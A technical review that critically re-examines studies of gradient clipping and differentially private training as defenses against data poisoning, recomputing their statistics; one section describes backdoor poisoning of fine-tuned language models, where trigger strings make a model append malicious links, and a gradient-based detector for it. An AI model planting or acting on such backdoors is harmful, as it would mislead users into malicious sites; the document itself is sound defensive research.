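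The other two attacks are indiscriminate, meaning that they aim to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. One flips labels at random, and the other uses a method that Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues published in 2017. For the second attack, the ratio rose from 2.497 to 3.645 with clipping, which means that the poison average became longer relative to the clean average. Hong and colleagues concluded that the poison gradients were smaller in the clipped model and had less influence on it, but that does not follow from a higher ratio. If the poison average did get shorter, the clean average must have shrunk to less than 69% of its earlier length. With 4,320 poisons and 10,800 clean images, the summed poison gradient was as long as the summed clean gradient without clipping and 1.46 times as long with it. The accuracy results agree with this reading, since clipping did not reduce the damage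 from this attack.

Hong and colleagues' later analysis of these poisons suggests why. Of the 4,320 poisons, 3,970 are copies of a single coat picture, and the other 350 are copies of two dress pictures. Identical images have identical gradients, so the copies push the model in the same direction at every step. Clipping limits the gradient of each copy but not the number of copies. The model learned these poisons before the clean data. Its accuracy on them stayed above 90%, while its accuracy on clean images stayed below 80%.

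### What averaging the gradients hides

The ratios near 2.5 in the table have a simple explanation that has little to do with poisoning. When training has settled at a minimum, the gradients of all examples sum to zero. If there are $n_p$ poisons and $n_c$ clean images, then

$$n_p\,\bar g_p = -\,n_c\,\bar g_c \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \frac{\|\bar g_p\|}{\|\bar g_c\|} = \frac{n_c}{n_p}.$$

For 10,800 clean images and 4,320 poisons, this ratio is exactly 2.5 and the cosine similarity is −1. Hong and colleagues measured 2.527 and 2.497 for two very different attacks, within about 1% of it. A logistic-regression model on two classes converges easily, so the ratios for ordinary training probably reflect the numbers of clean images and poisons.

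The equation holds for any division of the training set. If a model is trained to the minimum on 15,120 clean images, the average gradient of 4,320 of them picked at random will also be 2.5 times as long as that of the remaining images and point the opposite way. A random group of clean images, equal in number to the poisons, would have served as a control, but Hong and colleagues did not report one.

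Averaging also hides the lengths of individual gradients, which are what clipping limits. Clean gradients partly cancel, so their average can be far shorter than any one of them. If 10,000 clean gradients of length 1 were all perpendicular to each other, their average would have length 0.01. A single poison gradient of length 1 would then give a ratio of 100, although per-example clipping would treat it exactly like every clean gradient. The ratio of 7.46 for the one-poison attack therefore does not show that the poison's gradient was longer than a typical clean gradient.

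### A few poisons do most of the work

Work on gradient matching has examined individual poisons, which Hong and colleagues' averages do not distinguish. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) tried different subsets of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images to find the smallest one that still changed the target's label. They call the poisons in this subset effective. Training with only the other poisons does not change the label. For gradient matching against a network trained from scratch, 8% of the poisons (40 images) were effective. For Bullseye Polytope against a network in which the victim retrained only the last layer, about 90% were.

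Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to the number of parameters involved. A poison for from-scratch training has to match the target's gradient across the whole network, which few images can do within a small perturbation bound, while a poison for last-layer retraining only has to match the gradient of the last layer, which has far fewer parameters. The attack also differs between the two settings, so the training method may not account for the whole gap. Testing every subset of 500 images is infeasible, so 8% is the smallest share they found, and a smaller one might also have worked.

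An experiment in *Witches' Brew* suggests that a poisoning attack does not always depend on a small, fixed subset of its poisons. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, and then deleted a random half of the victim's training data, clean and poisoned images alike. The attack still succeeded in all five runs, and it succeeded in 60% of runs when they deleted 70% of the data. If the attack had needed every member of a small subset, deleting half of the poisons at random would usually have broken it. However, the deletion also removed clean images, so the share of poisons stayed about the same, and the result may not hold on CIFAR-10.

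Yang and colleagues also tested whether a victim could identify effective poisons by their loss. During training, they dropped the images with the highest loss, or with the lowest confidence in the correct label, at several thresholds. Both rules removed many clean images and failed to eliminate the effective poisons. When they projected the network's representations onto two dimensions, effective poisons appeared inside the poison class, inside the target's class, or on the border between classes, depending on the stage of training.

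Effective poisons did stand out in the direction of their gradients. Within a few epochs of training on poisoned data, before the network started to misclassify the target, their gradients became more similar to the target's gradient and less similar to each other. Yang and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss around each starting image. Where the loss is smooth, a small perturbation can hardly change the gradient, so the poison's gradient stays close to those of ordinary images in its class and the poison has little effect. Where the loss has sharp regions nearby, the attacker can change the gradient much more. Each effective poison starts from a different image, and its gradient moves toward the target's along a different path, so it resembles neither the gradients of its class nor those of the other poisons.

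To measure this isolation, Yang and colleagues chose a set of central examples in each class and assigned every other image to the central example with the nearest gradient. A central example with no images assigned to it forms a cluster of one. In from-scratch training, most of the effective gradient-matching poisons were in clusters of one by epoch 10, and most of the rest were by epoch 20. In last-layer retraining with Bullseye Polytope poisons, isolation took one or two epochs. Clean images formed larger clusters as training went on. These measurements are limited because they use the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer, a shorter vector that stands in for the full gradient. They also come from runs with Yang and colleagues' defense switched on, which deleted isolated images as training continued.

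### How poisons can agree with the target but not with each other

It may seem odd that poisons can all point toward the target's gradient and yet be unlike one another, but in a space with millions of dimensions this is easy. Let each of $P$ poison gradients have the same length and cosine similarity $c$ with $g_{adv}$, and let the parts that do not point along $g_{adv}$ be perpendicular to each other. Any two poisons then have a cosine similarity of only $c^2$, while their sum has

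$$\cos\left(\sum_{j=1}^{P} g_j,\; g_{adv}\right) = \frac{Pc}{\sqrt{P^2c^2 + P(1-c^2)}}.$$

With 40 poisons and $c = 0.3$, the gradients of two poisons have a similarity of 0.09 with each other, and the sum of all 40 gradients has a similarity of 0.89 with the attacker's direction. With 500 poisons and $c = 0.1$, these similarities are 0.01 and 0.91. The gradient-matching objective depends only on the sum, so the attacker gains nothing by making the individual poisons resemble each other.

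Per-example clipping depends only on a gradient's length, so it treats a poison gradient of ordinary length like a clean one, even if their directions differ.

Geiping and colleagues plotted alignment curves for a network trained on poisoned data and one trained on clean data. At each step they computed the cosine similarity between $g_{adv}$ and the gradient of the whole mini-batch, then averaged the results over the epoch. The curves therefore reflect the clean images as well as the poisons, and many batches contain one poison or none. The poisoned network's curve stayed positive, so the 500 poisons probably outweighed any opposition from the 49,500 clean images. In that case, if the clean images did oppose $g_{adv}$ on average, the average poison's gradient must have had a component along $g_{adv}$ at least 99 times as large as the average clean image's component against it.

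That comparison does not separate the length of a gradient from its direction. A poison's gradient can have a large component along $g_{adv}$ because it is long or because it is closely aligned with $g_{adv}$, and clean gradients can contribute little along $g_{adv}$ because they cancel one another. The two networks also have different parameters in every epoch, and therefore different values of $g_{adv}$, so the gap between the curves is not due only to the poisons' effect on the batch gradient.

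### Whether gradient-matching poisons have long gradients

Hong and colleagues describe poison gradients as longer and differently oriented, which is only partly true for gradient matching. There is good evidence that the gradients of effective poisons turn toward the target's gradient and away from those of their own class. The ineffective poisons, which made up 92% of the poisons in Yang and colleagues' from-scratch experiment, form clusters within the poison class. Direct measurements of gradient length appear to be missing. Geiping and colleagues report none, and Yang and colleagues mainly report similarities and distances.

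The last layer of a classifier shows why a poison does not need a long gradient. For an image with features $f$, predicted probabilities $p$ and a label vector $e_y$ (1 for the labeled class and 0 elsewhere), the gradient of the last layer's weights is $(p - e_y)f^\top$, and its length is $\|p - e_y\|\,\|f\|$. Suppose the attacker wants an image of a fish classified as a dog. The clean network is nearly certain that the image shows a fish, so with the label "dog" the error vector $p - e_y$ has a length of about 1.41. Suppose also that a poison looks like a dog, is labeled "dog", and gets a 97% probability of "dog" and 3% of "fish" from the network. Its error vector points in the same direction and is 3% as long. If both images have feature vectors of length 10, the target's gradient in this layer has length 14 and the poison's 0.42. Considering this layer alone, a clipping norm of 1 would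 shorten the target's gradient and leave the poison's unchanged. To match the target's direction in the whole layer, the poison's features must also resemble the target's, but the objective does not require the poison's error to be large.

The same formula connects Yang and colleagues' result on loss to clipping. With ten classes, the length of the error vector is between 1.05 and 1.41 times one minus the probability of the correct label, so images with a high loss tend to have long last-layer gradients unless their features are unusually short. Dropping images with a loss above 2 removes those for which the network gives the correct label a probability below 14%. This kind of rule missed the effective poisons, so they probably did not have the longest gradients in the training set.

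Another of Yang and colleagues' findings suggests, by contrast, that some effective poisons may have fairly long gradients, at least in the clean network in which they measured distances between gradients. They argue that an effective poison must be a short distance from the target in gradient space. Vectors that are close together have similar lengths, and the mislabeled target's gradient is long. This does not settle how long a poison's gradient is, however, because a poison can be closer to the target than other poisons are and still be far from it.

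The attacker can also choose, to some extent, which images to poison. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) describes a backdoor attack that uses gradient matching and has a separate step for selecting the data to poison. An attacker could use such a step to favor images with large gradients if the victim does not clip, or small gradients if the victim does. Measuring how much clipping affects gradient-matching poisons would require recording the gradient norm of every poison, and of the clean images in the same batches, throughout training.

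### Poisoned text for language models

Recent work on backdoors in language models finds a signature of poisoning that does not depend on gradient length. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies fine-tuning, the continued training of an existing language model on new examples. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a rare string of letters or a biblical style, to some of the questions and gives those questions answers that end with a malicious link. The labels are therefore wrong, as in the white-square experiment.

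Before training, Zhao and colleagues compute the gradient of each example separately for the model's output layer, which converts its internal representation into scores for the next word. This gradient is a matrix. They take a part of it and calculate its 16 largest singular values, $s_1$ to $s_{16}$, which measure how much of the gradient lies along each of its main directions. They then convert these values into shares and compute a normalized entropy:

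$$q_k = \frac{s_k}{\sum_{l=1}^{16} s_l}, \qquad \bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} q_k \log q_k.$$

The score is near 0 when one direction dominates and equals 1 when all 16 directions are equally strong. Poisoned examples had higher scores than clean ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between trigger and response from a poisoned example, which spreads the example's gradient over more directions.

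With Llama-2-7B, four question-answering datasets, four kinds of trigger and 10% of examples poisoned, their filter caught every poison in all 16 combinations. It was less precise on WebQA, where more than 40% of the examples it flagged were clean. Its F1 score (a combined measure of missed poisons and false alarms) also depended on the layer, reaching 99.8% with the output layer and 25% with the best of the small adapter matrices that the developer actually trains.

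Answer length may explain part of the signal. The output-layer gradient is a sum with one term per predicted word or word fragment, and each term can add at most one nonzero singular value. If the training loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, the gradient for a clean answer of three fragments has at most three nonzero singular values and a score of at most 0.40. The malicious ending adds many more terms, which raises the maximum possible score. Poisoned answers as short as the clean ones might be harder to detect.

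The score would not distinguish poisoned images from clean ones at the last layer of an image classifier, because each image gives one prediction and its gradient $(p - e_y)f^\top$ has a single nonzero singular value whether or not the image is poisoned. Gradients of other layers, such as those that apply the same weights at many positions in the image, can have more than one nonzero singular value, but Zhao and colleagues did not test image models.

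Multiplying a gradient by any positive number does not change its score, because the shares $q_k$ stay the same. A poisoned example can therefore have a high score and a short gradient, and per-example clipping does not change its score.

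## Tests against feature-collision poisons during retraining

Hong and colleagues ran their main tests of gradient shaping on victims who retrain an existing model. The attacker uses the feature-collision method of Shafahi and colleagues and knows the victim's model and its parameters. Clipping should work well during retraining because the clean gradients are already short and the gradient of a single poison stands out.

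### Three models and an attacker with up to 100 tries

Hong and colleagues used logistic regression for Purchase-100 (here 10,000 records), a network with 256 hidden units for FashionMNIST, and a small network with two convolutional layers for CIFAR-10. They trained each model on clean data for 100 epochs in batches of 100, then retrained it for 50 epochs on the same data plus the poisons. In the main experiments, they used the defense in both training and retraining.

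The experiments first tried clipping norms of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.1 without noise, then fixed the norm at one value and tried noise multipliers of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 1, 2 and 4. This covers 13 of the 45 possible settings per dataset, so a better pair may exist. The highlighted settings did well against the same targets used for the search, whereas a real victim has to choose $C$ and $\sigma$ without seeing the attack.

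The experiments used 100 test examples from one class of each dataset as targets. The poisons for each target started from the 100 test examples in another class with the most similar features. The attacker optimized each poison for at most 10,000 steps and used only those that came within 3.5 of the target in feature space.

On Purchase-100, the model is logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. The features are therefore the record itself, and a poison that collides with the target is a similar purchase record with a different label. If the entries are 0 or 1, a distance of 3.5 means that the two records differ in about 12 of the 100 items. People can't check a purchase record's label at a glance, as they could a photograph's, so "clean-label" here means only that the attacker kept the label of the starting record. All the trials that used several poisons or applied the defense in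 only one stage come from this dataset.

### How Hong and colleagues counted successes

A one-poison attack counted as successful if any candidate poison made the model misclassify the target at any epoch of retraining, provided that the relative accuracy drop (RAD) stayed within 0.05. The attacker had up to 100 poisons per target and 50 epochs per poison. If the candidates were independent and each had a 0.63% chance of success, 100 candidates would flip 47% of the targets. The measured rates apply to an attacker who can rehearse the retraining on a copy of the victim's model and choose a poison that works. An attacker with a single attempt would probably do much worse.

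Read literally, the criterion counts any wrong label as a success, not just the attacker's. This matters when the defense weakens the model, because a weak model misclassifies many images without any attack. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024), a later study of a different defense by the same first author, reports this effect. As the defense grew stronger and accuracy fell from about 70% to 27%, the measured success of some attacks rose from 2–7% to 10–13%, which the paper attributes to the poor model. If a model with 27% accuracy spread its errors evenly over nine wrong classes, it would accidentally give a target the attacker's label 8% of the time and some wrong label 73% of the time.

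A simple control would have been to retrain the defended model without poisons and count how many targets it misclassified at any point during the 50 epochs. Hong and colleagues do not describe such a run.

The accuracy condition could have caused the opposite problem, because Hong and colleagues use RAD for both the damage done by poisons and the accuracy lost to the defense. If they had measured the 0.05 limit against an undefended model, any defense that lowered accuracy by more than 5% would have reduced the poisons' success rate to zero by definition. But they report a success rate of 21% for a CIFAR-10 model with a RAD of 0.48, so they probably compared each poisoned model with a clean model trained the same way.

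The accuracy condition becomes stricter as the defended model gets weaker. A relative accuracy drop (RAD) of 0.05 is four percentage points for a model with 80% accuracy but only one point for a model with 20% accuracy. The noise in training could easily cause a one-point drop, so some attacks that did flip the target may have counted as failures.

The denominators also vary. Hong and colleagues define the success rate as a share of 100 targets, but their rate of 46.58% for undefended Purchase-100 models is 34 of 73, and some rates for defended models are out of 78. They may have left out targets that the model already misclassified, or those for which no poison came close enough. With samples this small, a gap of a few percentage points between two settings is weak evidence of a real difference.

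### One poison

| Dataset | Training | Attack success rate | RAD from the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | Ordinary | 46.58% | – |
| Purchase-100 | $C = 0.1$ | 9.33% | Below 0.1 |
| Purchase-100 | $C = 4$, $\sigma = 0.01$ | 8.97% | Below 0.1 |
| FashionMNIST | $C = 1$ | 1.33% | 0.04 |
| FashionMNIST | $C = 2$, $\sigma = 0.8$ | 0% | Below 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 50.00% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | $C = 0.1$ | 21.00% | 0.48 |
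| CIFAR-10 | $\sigma = 0.4$, with clipping | 21.21% | 0.15 |

Clipping alone cut the success rate to a fifth on Purchase-100 and left about one target in 75 misclassified on FashionMNIST. Both models lost little accuracy. Hong and colleagues considered a RAD of 0.1 acceptable if the success rate halved, and the results on both datasets met that standard.

On CIFAR-10, clipping gradients to a norm of 0.1 more than halved the attack's success rate, to 21%, but the model also lost almost half its accuracy. With a learning rate of 0.02, no step could be longer than 0.002, which is probably too short for a convolutional network to learn the task in 100 epochs. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary errors by an undertrained model.

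The accuracy loss was 0.48 with clipping alone and 0.15 with clipping and noise. Noise normally lowers accuracy, so the two runs probably used different clipping norms. Hong and colleagues give no clipping norm when they discuss the noisy run, and a looser one would let the network take longer steps and learn more. The comparison therefore doesn't show that noise harms accuracy less than clipping does. Even the smaller CIFAR-10 loss exceeds the standard of 0.1.

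The undefended rate of 50% on CIFAR-10 is also surprising, because a single poison failed when Shafahi and colleagues trained every layer of a small network on CIFAR-10 images. Hong and colleagues do not say that they froze any layers. Their attacker's many candidates and epochs may explain much of the difference. If so, the defense was partly preventing an attack that works only with many tries.

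### Several poisons

Hong and colleagues then allowed several poisons per target. With clipping alone, the attack on logistic regression succeeded for at least 94.67% of targets at every clipping norm. The average number of poisons needed for a success rose from 1.08 at $C = 8$ to 5.43 at $C = 0.1$, where the RAD was only 0.011. Clipping norms below 0.1 didn't raise the number further and began to reduce accuracy more.

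The starting average of 1.08 poisons per successful attack, at $C = 8$, does not fit the paper's other results. In an undefended model, a single poison worked for 34 of 73 targets, so if the other 39 needed at least two, the average cannot be lower than 1.53. A separate table gives it as 1.79. An average of 1.08 would mean that more than 90% of successful attacks needed just one poison, and that attacks needed about 40% fewer poisons with loose clipping than with none. The two experiments probably differed in some way that the paper leaves out. Measured from 1.79, the increase under tight clipping is threefold rather than fivefold.

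Several poisons succeed where one fails because clipping limits each example's contribution but not their combined contribution. In this test, the poisons' effects must have added up mainly across steps, as each poison appeared once per epoch for 50 epochs. Hong and colleagues instead attribute the result to several poisons sharing a batch, so that their clipped gradients add up within one step. But with five poisons among about 10,000 records and batches of 100, only about one batch in 1,000 contains two of them.

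Clean records near the target carry its true label and pull the decision boundary back when a poison moves it. After clipping, one poison can contribute no more to an update than one clean record whose gradient reaches the clipping limit, so a few such neighbors can outweigh it. Offsetting five poisons in nearly the same place takes about five times as much opposing gradient. An attacker can add more poisons while the number of clean records near the target stays fixed.

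The optimizer may also have weakened the defense. Under plain SGD with the stated learning rate of 0.08, the displacement limit for 5.43 poisons at $C = 0.1$ over 50 epochs is 0.022. Moving a logistic-regression model that far changes the gap between two classes' scores by at most 0.31, even for a customer who bought all 100 items. The attacker could have flipped more than 94% of the targets directly only if nearly all of them were already close to a tie.

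The Adam optimizer could explain the discrepancy, because it divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients have been. If clipping makes every gradient 40 times shorter, Adam takes steps of about the same length as before, so clipping doesn't put a fixed limit on a poison's push as it does with SGD. Clipping still reduces a poison's weight relative to other records. Hong and colleagues mention both SGD and Adam in the caption for these results, and their tests of the defense in a single stage used Adam.

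Noise stopped most of the attacks that used several poisons, but it also greatly reduced the models' accuracy. On logistic regression with $C = 4$ and a noise multiplier of 0.4, the attack success rate fell to 7.14%, and the successful attacks needed 27.5 poisons on average. The RAD was 0.748, so the model kept only about a quarter of its accuracy. For a network with a hidden layer, the attack success rate was 0% at a noise multiplier of 1, with a RAD of 0.612.

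The 7.14% also comes from very few attacks. With a denominator of 100 or less, only 1 of 14 and its multiples up to 7 of 98 round to this value, and an average of 27.5 poisons requires an even number of successes. If each target counted once, the result must therefore be 2 of 28, 4 of 56 or 6 of 84. If Hong and colleagues left out targets that the weakened model already misclassified, 2 of 28 is the most likely, since such a model would classify at most about 25 of 100 targets correctly.

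Hong and colleagues attribute this drawback to the constant size of the noise. Gradients shrink as a model learns, but DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout, so late in training the noise obscures what is left to learn. They suggest measuring the average length of the gradients in each epoch and scaling the noise in the next epoch to match. An attacker would have to alter a large part of the data to change that average much. The method would take more computation and void the privacy guarantee, and they left it to future work.

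The proposal has another weakness in retraining. After 100 epochs of training, a model's gradients on clean examples are small, so the scaled noise would be small from the start. A poison the model has not yet fitted would still have a large gradient, which the noise would do little to mask.

### Defending only one stage of training

Some victims download a public model and control only how they retrain it, while others train and publish models that strangers will retrain without any defense. Hong and colleagues tested both cases on Purchase-100 with logistic regression, Adam, a clipping norm of 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.01.

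| First 100 epochs, clean data | Next 50 epochs, poisoned data | Success with one poison | Success with several poisons | Average poisons per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.58% (34 of 73) | 100% (73 of 73) | 1.79 |
| Ordinary | Clipped and noised | 17.81% (13 of 73) | 61.64% (45 of 73) | 2.47 |
| Clipped and noised | Ordinary | 16.67% (13 of 78) | 100% (78 of 78) | 3.47 |

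Against a single poison, defending either stage alone cut the success rate by almost two thirds. The resulting rates, 13 of 73 and 13 of 78, do not differ meaningfully. Defending both stages with the same clipping norm and noise multiplier lowered the rate to 8.97%, which matches 7 of 78. The two stages seem to provide partly separate protection.

When the attacker could use several poisons, defending only the retraining stage protected 28 of 73 targets. Defending only the base model protected none, but made the attacker use about twice as many poisons. The average of 2.47 poisons understates how many the attacker needs because it covers only successful attacks, leaving out the 28 targets that resisted.

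It is less obvious why a base model trained on clean data with clipping and noise should resist poisons introduced later, when the victim uses neither. Hong and colleagues studied this question on a toy dataset of 700 points in the plane, arranged in two interlocking half-moons. The network trained with DP-SGD drew a more complicated boundary between the classes, with a narrower band of uncertainty around it. They concluded that the network's higher confidence makes its decisions harder to overturn, so the attacker's gradients have to move it further.

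This cannot be the whole explanation for Purchase-100, because logistic regression produces only straight boundaries. Higher confidence could still play a part, but it would be unusual, since clipping tends to limit the influence of the examples with the largest gradients, which a model usually gets wrong. Measuring each target's margin (the gap between the scores of its true class and the next best class) in the two base models would show whether the targets started further from the boundary in the defended model.

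### Attacks on overall accuracy

Hong and colleagues also measured how much the two indiscriminate attacks lowered the accuracy of their dress-and-coat classifiers, adding up to 40% as many poisons as there were clean images. At 40%, randomly flipped labels caused a RAD of 0.028 in an undefended model and 0.011 with a clipping norm of 4. Adding noise again increased the damage. The attack by Steinhardt and colleagues caused a RAD of 0.178 without a defense. Clipping norms between 4 and 8 did not reduce it, a norm of 2 raised it to 0.217, and noise made little difference. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic because its poisons are copies of just three images, so a victim who deleted exact duplicates would remove nearly all of them.

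### Later tests with Bullseye Polytope

Two later papers tested DP-SGD against Bullseye Polytope, the stronger successor to feature collision, and got nearly opposite results. Both used CIFAR-10, an 18-layer ResNet and a perturbation bound of 16.

| Test | Training | Attack success rate | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues (2021) | Ordinary | 100% | 91.97% |
| Geiping and colleagues (2021) | Noise 0.0001 | 100% | 92.72% |
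| Geiping and colleagues (2021) | Noise 0.001 | 100% | 91.26% |
| Geiping and colleagues (2021) | Noise 0.01 | 85% | 69.78% |
| Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) | Ordinary | 100% | 93.5% |
| Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) | DP-SGD with $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ | 7% | 93.9% |

The first four rows come from *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021). Their victim retrained only the last layer, which favors the attacker because the features stay fixed. They ran 20 attacks per setting, so 85% is 17 of 20. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin used Opacus, a library for private training, and ran 100 attacks on a victim who fine-tunes a pre-trained model.

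The two groups probably did not clip in the same way. Clipping each example's gradient is slow, and Hong, Carlini and Kurakin say that DP-SGD can lengthen training by an order of magnitude. In another experiment by Geiping and colleagues, training took 17 minutes and 47 seconds with DP-SGD and 16 minutes and 47 seconds without it. This 6% increase suggests that they clipped only the average gradient of each batch, as they had in *Witches' Brew*. That would have left the poisons' weight relative to clean images unchanged, and the attack succeeded every time until the noise was large enough to lower accuracy by 22 points. Opacus clips each example's gradient separately.

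The noise differed too. If 0.01 is the standard deviation of the noise on each entry of the batch average, then with $C = 1$ and batches of 128 it corresponds to a noise multiplier of 1.28. That would explain the fall in accuracy to 69.78%, especially if the base model was trained with the same noise. Networks trained from scratch with DP-SGD in the same paper's backdoor test reached a similar 69.33%. But if 0.01 is the noise multiplier as Abadi and colleagues define it, the noise would be 128 times weaker and should have had little effect on accuracy.

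Hong, Carlini and Kurakin's result is the more favorable one for the defense, but the defended model's accuracy needs explaining. It was 0.4 points more accurate than the undefended model, although a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ requires far more noise than a multiplier of 0.01, even with a $\delta$ as loose as 0.05. This could happen if the victim retrained only the last layer, because the noise would then affect only 5,130 parameters in this network.

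It could also happen if the base model already classified CIFAR-10 well and the defended retraining hardly changed it. A nearly frozen model keeps its accuracy and its correct label for the target. The defense would then work for a victim who has little to learn from the new data, but might not work for someone retraining the model for a new task. Comparing the model's accuracy before and after retraining would distinguish these cases. Even at 7%, some attacks probably succeeded, since a model that misclassifies 6% of images would give a target the attacker's label by accident less than 1% of the time.

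Aghakhani and colleagues place the target's features among those of the poisons. If the features stay fixed during retraining, a linear last layer can classify the target correctly only by misclassifying at least one poison in its training set. Clipping and noise can cause this error only by making the layer fit its training data less closely, which may also reduce accuracy on unusual clean images.

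Convex Polytope, the attack that Bullseye Polytope improved on, would be a poor test of a defense on CIFAR-10. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin found that it succeeded only 12–16% of the time against undefended models, even though the attacker knew the victim's network. On Tiny ImageNet it succeeded 95% of the time, so a defense would have much more to prevent. The attacker's knowledge mattered as much as the dataset. When the victim fine-tuned a network the attacker did not know, Poison Frogs, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope each succeeded at most 10% of the time against undefended models on CIFAR-10.

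## Experiments that separate clipping from noise and privacy

DP-SGD clips gradients, adds noise and, if the noise is strong enough, guarantees privacy. Any of the three could explain why it stops a poison. Hong and colleagues got most of the benefit from clipping alone against single feature-collision poisons on Purchase-100, but Geiping and colleagues considered noise the part that matters. Noise usually lowers accuracy, so a victim who needs only clipping would benefit from leaving it out. In *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, Oprea and Jagielski (2021) tested private training without gradient clipping, and clipping without noise.

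### Vulnerability and friendly fire

Oprea and Jagielski ask whether a defense does better than no defense, both on the target and elsewhere. Their measure for the target, vulnerability, uses the model's loss on the target with its true label. Let $L_{\text{clean}}$ and $L_{\text{pois}}$ be this loss after ordinary training on clean and on poisoned data, and let $L^{\text{def}}_{\text{pois}}$ be the loss after defended training on the poisoned data, each averaged over many runs. Then

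$$V = \frac{L^{\text{def}}_{\text{pois}} - L_{\text{clean}}}{L_{\text{pois}} - L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

A vulnerability of 0 means that the defense removes the attack's effect, 1 means that it does no better than ordinary training, and a value above 1 means that it does worse. Suppose an ordinary model gives the target's true class a probability of 90% after clean training and 40% after poisoning, and the defended model gives it 60%. The losses are 0.105, 0.916 and 0.511, so $V = 0.406/0.811 = 0.5$, which means that the defense has undone half of the increase in loss caused by poisoning.

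Friendly fire is the harm that a defense does to examples nobody attacked. For an example $x$ and a threshold $T$, it is the probability that the defense raises the loss by more than $T$:

$$FF = \Pr\left[\ell^{\text{def}}(x) - \ell(x) > T\right].$$

Both models train on the same data, which was clean in the reported experiments. For example, if an image has a loss of 0.05 under ordinary training and $T$ is 0.1, its friendly fire is 0.3 when the defended model's loss on it exceeds 0.15 in 30 of 100 runs.

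### Private training without clipping

Oprea and Jagielski trained privately with objective perturbation, which adds a random linear term to the loss of a logistic regression and minimizes the sum. The random term shrinks as $\varepsilon$ grows, and in the limit the method becomes ordinary training, so it isolates the effect of privacy.

The experiments used two datasets, the threes and fives in MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) and synthetic points on a circle, with all inputs scaled to length 1. For each target, five mislabeled copies of the target replaced five training examples. The main text gives 100 targets per dataset and the appendix gives 20.

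| Data | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy | Vulnerability, median (middle half of targets) | Friendly fire, median ($T = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.5 | 92.0% | 4.32 (3.81–5.30) | 0.31 |
| Synthetic | 1 | 95.7% | 2.00 (1.74–2.34) | 0.11 |
| Synthetic | 2 | 97.5% | 1.16 (1.06–1.27) | 0.03 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.28 (10.41–88.02) | 0.37 |
| MNIST | 1 | 94.9% | 16.52 (9.14–57.76) | 0.28 |
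| MNIST | 2 | 97.2% | 9.23 (7.07–41.87) | 0.19 |

Private training was worse than no defense in every row, and stronger privacy made both measures worse. Ordinary training reached 100% accuracy on both datasets.

The largest vulnerability values are less alarming than they look, because the denominator is the damage the attack did to the ordinary model, and five poisons among more than 11,000 MNIST images may do very little. If the attack lowers the probability of the true class from 99% to 98%, and private training lowers it to 75%, vulnerability is about 27 even though all three models classify the target correctly.

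Measuring vulnerability by loss also puts noise at a disadvantage. In logistic regression, the loss on any example is a convex function of the parameters, so adding zero-mean noise to a trained model cannot lower the average loss on the target. Vulnerability would then be at least 1 whatever the attack. Objective perturbation adds its noise before the minimization, so this reasoning holds only approximately, but it still makes the result unsurprising. Noise would look better if measured by attack success rate, because it would sometimes correct the prediction on a target that the poisoned model always gets wrong.

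Oprea and Jagielski support their case with a comparison that does not use the vulnerability ratio. For each of 100 points, they measured how much one poison raised the loss in ordinary training and how often private models trained without the attack classified the point correctly. The correlation was −0.96 on the synthetic data at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and −0.83 on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 1$, with the poisoning damage on a logarithmic scale for MNIST. Private models were thus less accurate on points that were easier to poison. A likely reason is that these points lie close to the decision boundary, where a small movement in either direction changes the prediction. Noise added to protect these points may therefore cause the model to misclassify them even without an attack.

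### Clipping without noise

Oprea and Jagielski then trained a logistic regression model on MNIST for 20 epochs in batches of 250, with per-example clipping and a noise multiplier of 0. They used the same attack with five mislabeled copies.

| Clipping norm $C$ | Accuracy (95.7% without clipping) | Vulnerability, median (middle half of targets) | Share of targets with vulnerability below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
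| 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 (1.09 to 21.06) | Below 25% |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 (0.01 to 5.00) | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 (−0.50 to 2.08) | 60% |
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 (−0.57 to 3.50) | 50% |

The best setting, $C = 0.2$, removed about three quarters of the damage for the median target and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. A negative vulnerability means the defended model had a lower loss on the target than an ordinary model trained on clean data.

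The effect varied widely across targets, though. At $C = 0.2$, a quarter of the targets had a vulnerability above 2, so clipping at least doubled the damage for them. If there were 20 targets, as the appendix states, the shares of 45%, 60% and 50% are 9, 12 and 10 targets, and the differences could easily be chance. A change to training that shifted each target's loss at random would also help about half of the targets.

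Friendly fire was much lower than with private training, even though Oprea and Jagielski used a stricter threshold of 0.01. Its median was zero for the three smallest clipping norms and 0.03 for $C = 0.4$. But at $C = 0.2$, a quarter of the points had a friendly fire of at least 0.84, which means clipping raised their loss in nearly every run. At $C = 0.05$, the 75th percentile was zero although accuracy fell by almost eight points, so the harm must have fallen on a minority of images. When they define friendly fire, Oprea and Jagielski warn that a defense that discounts high-loss examples can look harmless on average while damaging rare kinds of input.

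The two experiments are not perfectly comparable. The ordinary model scored 100% on MNIST in the privacy experiment and 95.7% in the clipping experiment, so the vulnerability ratio has a different denominator in each. No run used both clipping and noise, so the results do not show whether noise adds any protection once the victim clips gradients.

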